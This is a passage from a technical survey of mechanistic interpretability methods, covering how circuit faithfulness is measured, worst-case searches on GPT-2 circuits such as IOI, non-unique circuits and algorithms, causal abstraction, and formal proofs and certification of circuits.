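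The circuits in that experiment had 3 to 13 heads, and their estimated average recoveries were between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 357 prompts to establish an average recovery of at least 0.95, while the simpler method still hadn't established this after 2,000.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions they expect to cause failures. It gives these less weight in the average, so the estimated quantity stays the same. In a test on a small image classifier, the better of two targeted schemes took a median of 118 trials to show that a simplified version of the network was less than 70 percent faithful, compared with 88 under ordinary sampling.

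The IOI bounds certify a fairly narrow claim. The score is the fraction of the logit difference that the circuit restores on each prompt, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. If the corrupted runs in the earlier two-prompt example score 0, the recoveries of 50 and 200 percent become 50 and 100 and average 75 percent, a third answer from the same four numbers. The cap hides every case where the circuit overshoots the model. A circuit can also average 0.95 while restoring nothing on 5 percent of prompts. Asiaee states that the method makes the estimate of a chosen metric reliable but can't show that the metric captures the mechanism.

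### Searching for the worst input

An average over random prompts may include very few failures, so it makes sense to search for them directly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), an early study of this kind, took 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and 1,000 corrupted prompts to supply the replacement activations. It ran the published circuits on all million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. It then repeated the experiment with matched pairs, in which the corrupted IOI prompt, for example, keeps the same place and object.

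| Circuit | Average, any pair | Worst case, any pair | Average, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The IOI circuit does badly even on average with unmatched pairs, which are a harsh test. With matched pairs the average is much better, but the worst case is still roughly 8.8 nats, about 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst matched prompts, the model gets the answer right, but the circuit confidently repeats the subject's name or outputs a name from the corrupted prompt.

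In the worst unmatched case, Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top word is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". Because "kiss" and "necklace" appear often among the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this on their own, since they contain only six different IOI prompts, three of which are about a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt seems to contain only men's names, so gender might explain the failures as well as romance does. However, Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the model's choice, which makes it plausible that the object plays some role.

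The Docstring failures seem to come from the replacement activations. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually answers "file" even though the word isn't in the original prompt. So under resample ablation, a claim about "every input" is incomplete, and we also need to specify whether it covers every pairing of an input with a corrupted prompt or only one chosen corrupted prompt for each input.

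This search was a large random sample, so the true worst case could be worse than any it found. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many samples it takes to bound all but the most extreme cases. To bound the KL divergence on 99 percent of pairs with 95 percent confidence, a researcher can draw 1,049 independent pairs and take the value that 99.5 percent of them don't exceed. Covering 99.9 percent of pairs with 99.9 percent confidence takes 31,236 pairs by a similar procedure. Guaranteeing a bound for every pair in a large domain requires running all of them or using formal verification.

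### When one exception refutes the claim

An average is the right target for questions about amounts, such as how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name comes from the 26 heads on typical prompts. It also suits comparisons between search methods. A single bad prompt doesn't refute a claim about an average. It doesn't refute a claim about 98 percent of prompts either, because refuting that claim requires counting the failures.

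One exception is enough to refute a claim about every input, or to undermine a claim that someone relies on as a guarantee. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso imagine a researcher editing a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, to bring it closer to human values. The model in training is rewarded for high scores, so training may push it toward the rare cases where the edit fails. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it shows why how often failures occur in a random sample can be a poor guide to how much they matter.

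An exception refutes a claim only if it falls within the claim's declared domain. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder what the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit would do if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb. A bomb isn't among the eight objects in their dataset, so a failure on such a prompt would not refute a claim about the listed prompts, but it would count against extending that claim to IOI in general.

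A counterexample also has to violate the relation that the claim states. On the ten worst Greater-Than pairs, the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's distributions is above 5 nats, but the circuit and the model give the same most likely year every time. Those pairs refute a claim that the divergence never exceeds 5 nats, but they aren't evidence against a claim that the top choice is always the same.

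## When two circuits or algorithms count as the same

Agreement on every input is the strictest standard based on outputs alone. Different computations can still produce the same outputs, so to compare mechanisms, researchers also need to know what happens when they change something inside the network.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Two systems are observationally equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in the set. They are equivalent under interventions if they also give the same output whenever a researcher makes the same change inside both, such as fixing an internal value.

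"The same change" is easy to define for a circuit and its model, because the circuit's components are also components of the model. An algorithm has variables instead, so someone has to match each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs still match each other after a researcher gives a variable the value it has on another input and gives the matched part of the network its activity on that other input.

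Exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose a network computes it with two hidden neurons. The OR neuron outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the AND neuron outputs 1 if both are, and the network outputs 1 if OR minus AND is above one half. Two algorithms could describe this network. The "not-both" algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they aren't both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. The "one-alone" algorithm checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

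| a, b | OR neuron | AND neuron | Only a | Only b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms give the same output as the network on all four inputs. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give the OR neuron the value it has on (1, 1), OR minus AND is 1, so the network outputs 1. The same swap in the not-both algorithm also gives 1. In the one-alone algorithm, both variables are 0 on both inputs, so swapping either of them leaves the output at 0. The one-alone algorithm therefore fails this test, whichever of its variables we match to the OR neuron.

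No other way of matching the one-alone algorithm's variables to the hidden neurons would work. The hidden neurons have the same values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but "only a" and "only b" each change between those inputs, so the hidden layer doesn't contain the information the algorithm needs. In this network, an intervention shows which of the two algorithms is right.

### The smallest circuit

Interventions don't always leave one candidate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, mainly study circuits that provably match a model over continuous ranges of inputs, but they also give a Boolean example that is simple enough to work through by hand. A network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six components:

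$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The network combines all six by XOR. Any value XORed with itself is 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is always x2. A circuit is faithful here if its components also combine to x2 on all four inputs. The circuit {v1} is faithful because v1 is x2. The circuit {v2, v4} is also faithful, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) is x2, and the two circuits have no components in common.

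Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" has at least four meanings. The table gives the definitions from Hadad and colleagues and how many of the 64 possible circuits satisfy each. Breaking a circuit means making it unfaithful.

| Notion | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components | 16 |
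| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} | 1 |

In this example, all 16 faithful circuits are quasi-minimal, so that condition rules out none of them. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which is still faithful.

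This matters for search methods that start with the whole network and delete one component at a time. In this example, the search would delete v6 and then stop with five components, because removing any one of them changes the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search reaches a locally minimal circuit if it continues until no single deletion is possible. The five-component circuit is locally minimal, but it is five times as large as necessary.

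Suppose a better search finds {v1}. This smallest circuit is the shortest correct summary of the output, but its size is not evidence that the network relies on it rather than on the other circuits. The components outside {v1} combine to 0, but so do the components outside {v2, v4}, which are v1, v3, v5 and v6. The cancellation therefore doesn't show that v1 alone produces the answer. Removing v2 from the intact network changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1. Someone who thought the network used only v1 would not expect this.

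### Counting every explanation

A Boolean example built to contain duplicates might not resemble a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations a trained network allows. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed.

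The researchers found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons in a way that fit the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that correspond to the not-both and one-alone algorithms. For each one, they searched for groups of neurons to match to its variables and tested the match by swapping values between inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The test therefore didn't separate the algorithms as it had in the two-neuron network, possibly because the extra neurons keep more information about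 which input was 1.

The total of 45,543 makes the problem look worse than it is because it counts interpretations separately even when they differ in only one gate. The more important results are that 85 circuits work and that two different algorithms both pass the intervention test.

The ambiguity also isn't limited to one network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network with at least one interpretation had more than one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also have far more to do, so the two effects oppose each other, and the experiments don't show which is stronger at that scale. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from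 ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can find one and then search for another that is as different as possible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this by penalising the second search for reusing edges from the first. On IOI, it found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, both circuits scored the right name above the other name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

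The paper argues that all these mechanisms are active when the model runs normally. High accuracy with everything else set to zero doesn't establish this, because a search that can switch more than 30,000 edges on or off may assemble a way to do the task that the intact model doesn't use.

A further reason for doubt is that removing the first circuit reduces the model's accuracy to 46 percent, about what guessing would give, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit doesn't do the task when the rest of the network is also running.

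The paper also finds a circuit with three edges that gets 86.7 percent of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7 (the copy-suppression head), and then to the output. The head receives no information about where to attend, so it must spread its attention evenly. It probably lowers each name's logit once for each time the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so Mary ends up with the higher logit. If that is right, the circuit solves IOI without the name movers' copying.

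Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31 percent. This is the reverse of the Boolean example, where deleting any one of the first five components changed the output but deleting the right pair did not. Deleting components one at a time can therefore make them look more or less important than they are.

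Requiring circuits to match more of the model's output also leaves fewer acceptable ones. When Edge Pruning scored IOI circuits only on the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent, though several different circuits still qualified.

### What the theorem assumes

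*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a theorem on why such circuits exist. It treats each edge as adding a certain amount to the model's logits. Let J_e(x) be the amount that edge e adds on prompt x. The theorem assumes that there are two sets of edges, A and B, with little overlap and nearly equal totals on every prompt:

$$\max_x \Big\| \sum_{e \in A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in B} J_e(x) \Big\|_\infty \le \delta$$

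The symbol on the left stands for the largest difference in any logit. The theorem also assumes that the edges' effects are additive, apart from a small error, and that every logit in either circuit stays within δ of the model's. The model's top choice must also lead by more than 2δ on every prompt. Both circuits then make the same top choice as the model, by the half-margin argument for tolerances.

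The conclusion follows, but the assumptions already contain most of it. Assuming that two nearly separate sets of edges have the same effect, and that both stay close to the model, amounts to assuming that there are two faithful circuits.

The proof is meant to show by counting that such a pair must exist. If there are fewer distinguishable totals than circuits, some circuits must have nearly the same total. However, the number of distinguishable totals grows very quickly with the number of prompts. As the proof counts edges, GPT-2 small has 156 that can be removed, which gives at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Tracking just two logits on 78 prompts gives 156 numbers to match. Even if each could take only two distinguishable values, there would be 2¹⁵⁶ combinations, as many as there could be circuits, and the argument would no longer guarantee a match. A finer graph has more edges, so the argument can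 work for more prompts, but it eventually fails for the same reason. The evidence that GPT-2 has several circuits for IOI therefore comes from the searches, not the theorem.

### When the matching does the computing

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm's internal steps, so it may set a stricter standard, depending on how freely researchers can match the algorithm's variables to the network. In early work, each variable corresponded to a group of neurons. A later method, distributed alignment search, first transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function called the alignment map, then matches variables to groups of the transformed numbers. Researchers usually restrict this map to something like a rotation because they assume that networks store information along straight directions.

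The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided four other assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
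- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

We can think of the map as a very large lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them and compute any of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can insert activations that make the remaining layers produce the same output as the algorithm. The match is then perfect, but only because the map itself has carried out the algorithm.

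This result does not apply to the two-neuron XOR network because its hidden layer produces the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which violates the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. The result is more likely to apply to language models, since Sutter and colleagues also show that the assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

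Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They matched Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an IOI algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible enough map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100 percent for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, such a map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn IOI around step 3,000.

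The maps worked on new prompts, but accuracy was low when those prompts used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data. Testing on new names can therefore expose a map that has merely memorised the old ones. On another task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent even with a flexible map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but it may be impossible to find in practice.

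Restricting the map to rotations also helps. The rotation's accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress on IOI, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute something the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to think the relevant information is stored linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The restriction doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons and still found two algorithms.

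### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Interchange interventions compare outputs, so they test an algorithm's intermediate steps only indirectly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that also compare the steps themselves. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and another, γ, translates back. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs:

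| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state after several steps, once translated, and the explanation's state after the same steps |
| Component equivalence | The same states after a single step, when the explanation starts from the network's translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output before and after the explanation takes over its first several steps |
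| Component replaceability | The network's output before and after the explanation takes over a single step |

The prefix axioms exist because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20 percent.

In the XOR network, the not-both algorithm satisfies all four axioms with no errors. The one-alone algorithm fails prefix equivalence, because no translation of the hidden layer can distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to two small transformers, one for modular addition and one for deciding whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

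Their caution is probably justified, because the four axioms don't limit how complicated α and γ can be. If every input produces different activations, α can identify the input and compute whatever the explanation requires, and γ can choose activations that give the right output. An explanation could then satisfy the axioms because α and γ do the computation themselves, which is also why unrestricted alignment maps succeed. The axioms require evidence about every step, but researchers still have to keep the translations simple.

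### Do two models share a circuit?

Researchers also ask whether two models, or two versions of the same model, use the same circuit, usually by extracting a circuit from each and measuring the overlap. Sheng and Fu show how unreliable this can be. They trained transformers to produce the next proof step in simple exercises in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The exercises follow fixed rules but use random names, so differences between circuits are less likely to come from changes in the task. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero.

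Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most selected connections in each model. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, about what two such lists get when they share eight heads. Most of this overlap came from how the procedure broke ties, so it is weak evidence that the models use largely the same circuit. Many heads had the same score, and the procedure ordered tied heads by their number, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same extracted circuits and scores, the index fell to 0.028, which corresponds to less than one shared head on average.

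An overlap score means little without a baseline for the same kind of object. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, barely above the random baseline of 0.155. Even extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an uninformative index of about 0.79, against a random baseline of about 0.76.

The result of comparing circuits can also depend on which kind of circuit researchers extract. One study used three kinds: a compact circuit that preserves the model's predictions, a wider graph that includes the parts that read and write information, and a graph chosen to keep the model's loss below a set limit. With the loss-limited graph, raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.08 changed which training conditions produced larger circuits. But at the main limit of 0.12, the training conditions ranked the same by circuit size whether a head's query and key (the two parts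 that determine where it attends) were treated as one component or two. Some claims about a circuit's size are therefore stable even when claims about exactly which components it contains are not.

Testing what the components do was more informative than measuring how much the circuits overlap. Some exercises combine two proof rules, and their circuits contain components that are absent from the circuits for either rule alone. In the sparse model, removing those components reduced accuracy on the combined exercises from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the exercise. Accuracy on the single-rule exercises stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. This is evidence that the extra components help combine the rules.

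In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, a definition that doesn't involve comparing components. To test this for two models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the explanation. They then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model. If the two models share an explanation, the variant should be closer to each about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1 and can be computed without specifying the explanation.

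They calibrated the score with six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, using 100 models for each algorithm. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models that sort the list with different algorithms, and 0.01 between models that sort and models that count duplicates.

On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But models in the same family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to IOI. The permutation experiment is better evidence because its models had known algorithms and varied architectures. The method also relies on having the right circuit, since a wrong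 one would produce variants that work differently from the original.

### One mechanism or a class of them

One response to these results is that an explanation should be unique and current standards are too weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which a valid mechanistic explanation refers to real entities in the model and traces a causal chain step by step. It is hard to see how two explanations that describe incompatible chains could both meet this definition. Méloux and colleagues add that people tend to feel they understand something only once they have a single coherent account of it.

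A unique explanation requires stricter criteria, and simplicity isn't enough. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest that an explanation should have to account for all of the network's internal states and give causal reasons for leaving components out. In the Boolean example, this would rule out {v1} as a full account, because it omits v2 to v5, which affect the output. The explanation would have to include all five and the fact that four of them cancel.

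The other response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If several explanations predict the model's behaviour and help people control it, any of them is acceptable. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, an investigation results in an equivalence class, the set of all explanations that meet a stated standard. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* similarly treats each circuit it finds as one valid realisation among many.

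Whether a class of circuits is a sufficient answer depends on the question. All 16 faithful circuits in the Boolean example imply that the output doesn't depend on x1, so any of them can answer that question. But they imply different things about what happens if v2 fails, so a circuit picked from the class can't be trusted on that point. One can find out by removing v2 from the full network and looking at the result.

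The comparison with mechanics therefore doesn't hold for many circuits. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every prediction, but two circuits with the same outputs can predict different results for an intervention. A class of equivalent algorithms can also be too large to be useful. If alignment maps are unrestricted, the class contains every algorithm that solves the task, so learning that an algorithm belongs to it adds nothing to what we already knew from the network's outputs.

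## What existing proofs about circuits state

A circuit claim is precise enough to prove once researchers have fixed the inputs, the ablation and the standard of agreement. Several groups have published proofs, but their theorems address different questions: how accurate a model is, how closely a circuit matches its model, and whether a search keeps reporting the same circuit when someone edits its data.

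### A lower bound on accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model to shorten a proof about its performance. They write a program B that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and they prove that

$$\forall M':\quad B(M') \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M'(x) \text{ is the right answer}\,]$$

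Here M' can be any model with the same architecture. Running B on a trained model M gives a number b, and it follows that M answers correctly on at least a fraction b of the inputs from D. The length of the proof is essentially the amount of computation needed to run B.

The test case is Max-of-K, a task in which a small transformer reads K whole numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no MLP, from different random starts, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head then copies what it attends to.

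Someone who knows nothing about this mechanism can prove the model's accuracy by running it on every sequence. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average over the numbers it reads. The model is right on the sequence 5, 9, 60, 12 if it is right on every simpler sequence made of 60 (the largest), 12 (the last) and copies of at most one other number from the original. This proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers.

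Still shorter proofs go through pairs. They can't check how everything else in the model combines, so they assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". The proof replaces the unexplained activity with whatever would hurt accuracy most, rather than with zeros or averages.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
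| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Going from all sequences to combinations of three makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Going from three to two makes the proof only another 16 times shorter and weakens the bound by 25 points. The last row shows that a weak bound can come from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor explanation.

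Neither a circuit nor an ablation appears in the theorem. The explanation only affects how Gross and colleagues write B. The inequality holds for every model, so a wrong explanation can make it less informative but not false. Even a perfect explanation can't give a bound above 60 percent if the model is right 60 percent of the time. A theorem about agreement between the model and the circuit would require scoring the model against the circuit's answers instead of the right answers. The general template allows this, since it accepts any scoring function, but the published theorems are about getting the maximum right.

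The bounds carry some information about the quality of an explanation. Some of the shorter proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number attended to. When the same proof method was applied to different models, those that fit this simplification more closely tended to get higher bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses bounds to choose between rival explanations. Earlier papers had proposed different algorithms for the same model, a small network that learns to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two permutations. The 2024 paper turned the earlier explanations and its own into proofs, and its own gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the same dispute to argue that researchers need systematic criteria for choosing between explanations, and describes compact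 proofs as a promising source of them.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that worst-case errors accumulate. In Max-of-K, the attention pattern is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

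*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) has the same difficulty. It shows how one could build a compact proof without writing it by hand, starting from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If layer l can stretch a difference by at most a factor K_l and adds an error e_l of its own, the total error obeys

$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

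If each of ten layers can double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10. The experiments mostly use a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. In them, the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

### Agreement over a continuous region

Hadad and colleagues prove something about the circuit itself. With M(x) and C_a(x) again standing for the outputs of the model and the circuit, an input-robust circuit satisfies

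$$\forall x \in Z:\quad \|C_a(x) - M(x)\| \le \delta$$

The replacement values a are fixed, for instance at zero, while x ranges over a continuous region Z. Z might contain every image that can be made from some chosen images by changing each pixel by at most a set amount. The claim is that the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's on every image in Z, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

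A patching-robust circuit reverses what varies:

$$\forall j \;\; \forall a \in H(Z):\quad \|C_a(x_j) - M(x_j)\| \le \delta$$

Now the inputs are a finite list of reference images x_j, and the replacement values vary. H(Z) contains all the activations that components outside the circuit can have when the model runs on an image in Z, which covers a range of resample ablations at once. A circuit can satisfy either condition without the other, but researchers can certify both in a single query.

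Existing verification software checks properties of one network, such as whether any input in a region can push an output past some limit. To compare two networks, Hadad and colleagues use a paired encoding, which treats a copy of the circuit and the full model as one large network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, the copy's missing components have constant values, and the verifier checks whether the difference between the two outputs stays within a limit. For patching robustness, the copy receives a reference image, while the full model receives any image from Z and supplies the activations for the copy's missing components.

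Comparing the model and the circuit on the same input can give a tighter bound on their difference than bounding each output separately. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, the model outputs x and the circuit outputs x + 0.01. On any shared input, the outputs differ by exactly 0.01. Bounding them separately shows only that the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the circuit's between 0.01 and 1.01, which allows a gap of up to 1.01.

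Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). They started from the whole network and tried deleting components one at a time (neurons for MNIST, convolutional filters for the others). One version of the search accepted a deletion if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on sampled images, and the other only if the verifier could prove that the circuit stayed within it across the whole region. The table gives averages over 100 batches of images, with one circuit per batch.

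| Dataset | Size, sampled check | Robust over the region, sampled check | Size, verified | Time per circuit, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search method guarantees that all of the verified circuits are robust. Most circuits from the sampled check are not robust, but fixing this takes only one to three more components on average. Verification takes longer than the sampled check, which took about 0.3 seconds or less.

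The results for replacement values are similar. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zero ablation stayed within the tolerance over the whole range of replacements in 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found with mean ablation did so in 33 to 63 percent. The verified circuits were about the same size as these, though smaller on MNIST (17 neurons compared with 19 or 20). On CIFAR-10, each verified circuit took about 90 minutes to find.

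These theorems concern whether a circuit matches the classifier, not whether the classifier is correct. If the classifier mistakes one traffic sign for another, a robust circuit must reproduce its scores for that image to within δ. The theorems also cover only the chosen regions, and an image of the same sign from another angle will usually lie outside them.

Verifiers still struggle with transformers, and text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed pixel. For his quotation-mark circuit, Somani instead used a solver over a finite set of prompts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the continuous regions but verify one layer of a language model at a time. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using features that are easier to interpret. For a transcoder T, which imitates an MLP, the condition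 is

$$\forall h \in H:\quad \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - T(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

where H is a region around the layer's activations on a sentence and its paraphrases. For GPT-2, the gap tends to grow in later layers. This isn't only because the verifier is too cautious, since direct searches for bad inputs also find larger gaps there. Retraining one replacement network with the verifier in mind cut the proven gap by about 90 percent. But Ladner and Althoff build H separately at each layer from sampled activations. They don't carry a region of inputs through the whole model, so the layer results don't add up to a guarantee from prompt to answer.

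### A circuit that survives edits to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that a circuit search can return something different when researchers change a few examples. Let S be the dataset and u a component, such as a neuron or an edge. Their method gives each component one of three labels: "in", "out" or "abstain". Write L_u(S) for the label. The theorem, which holds with 99.9 percent confidence in their experiments, is

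$$\forall u \text{ with } L_u(S) \in \{\text{in}, \text{out}\},\;\; \forall S' \text{ within } r \text{ edits of } S:\quad L_u(S') = L_u(S)$$

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The theorem is therefore about what the search returns, and the model's output doesn't appear in it.

To get the labels, Anani and colleagues delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, run an ordinary circuit search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the runs, it is in. If it is absent from more than a share τ, it is out. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. (In practice, the shares have to clear τ by enough to allow for sampling error.)

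The deletions are what make a guarantee possible. Suppose that someone replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the search then sees exactly the same data as before. So the replacement can change a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

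For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which allows one edit to a set of 50 images.

This argument shows only that the majority vote is stable, which is less than the theorem claims. Suppose a search includes some neuron whenever at least one of six particular images survives the deletions. This happens with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3 percent, so the method includes the neuron in the circuit. Removing one of the six images lowers the probability to 92.2 percent. Most runs still include the neuron, but the method now abstains, so the neuron drops out of the circuit. Putting the image back would add it again. The proof in the paper's appendix establishes only that the majority decision won't reverse.

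Large radii also need careful interpretation. For one GPT-2 task, Greater-Than, the method allows 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts, but it deletes each prompt with probability p = 0.99. Each run therefore uses one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of random deletions would leave none. A search without data can only return some default, which would be stable simply because it doesn't depend on the prompts.

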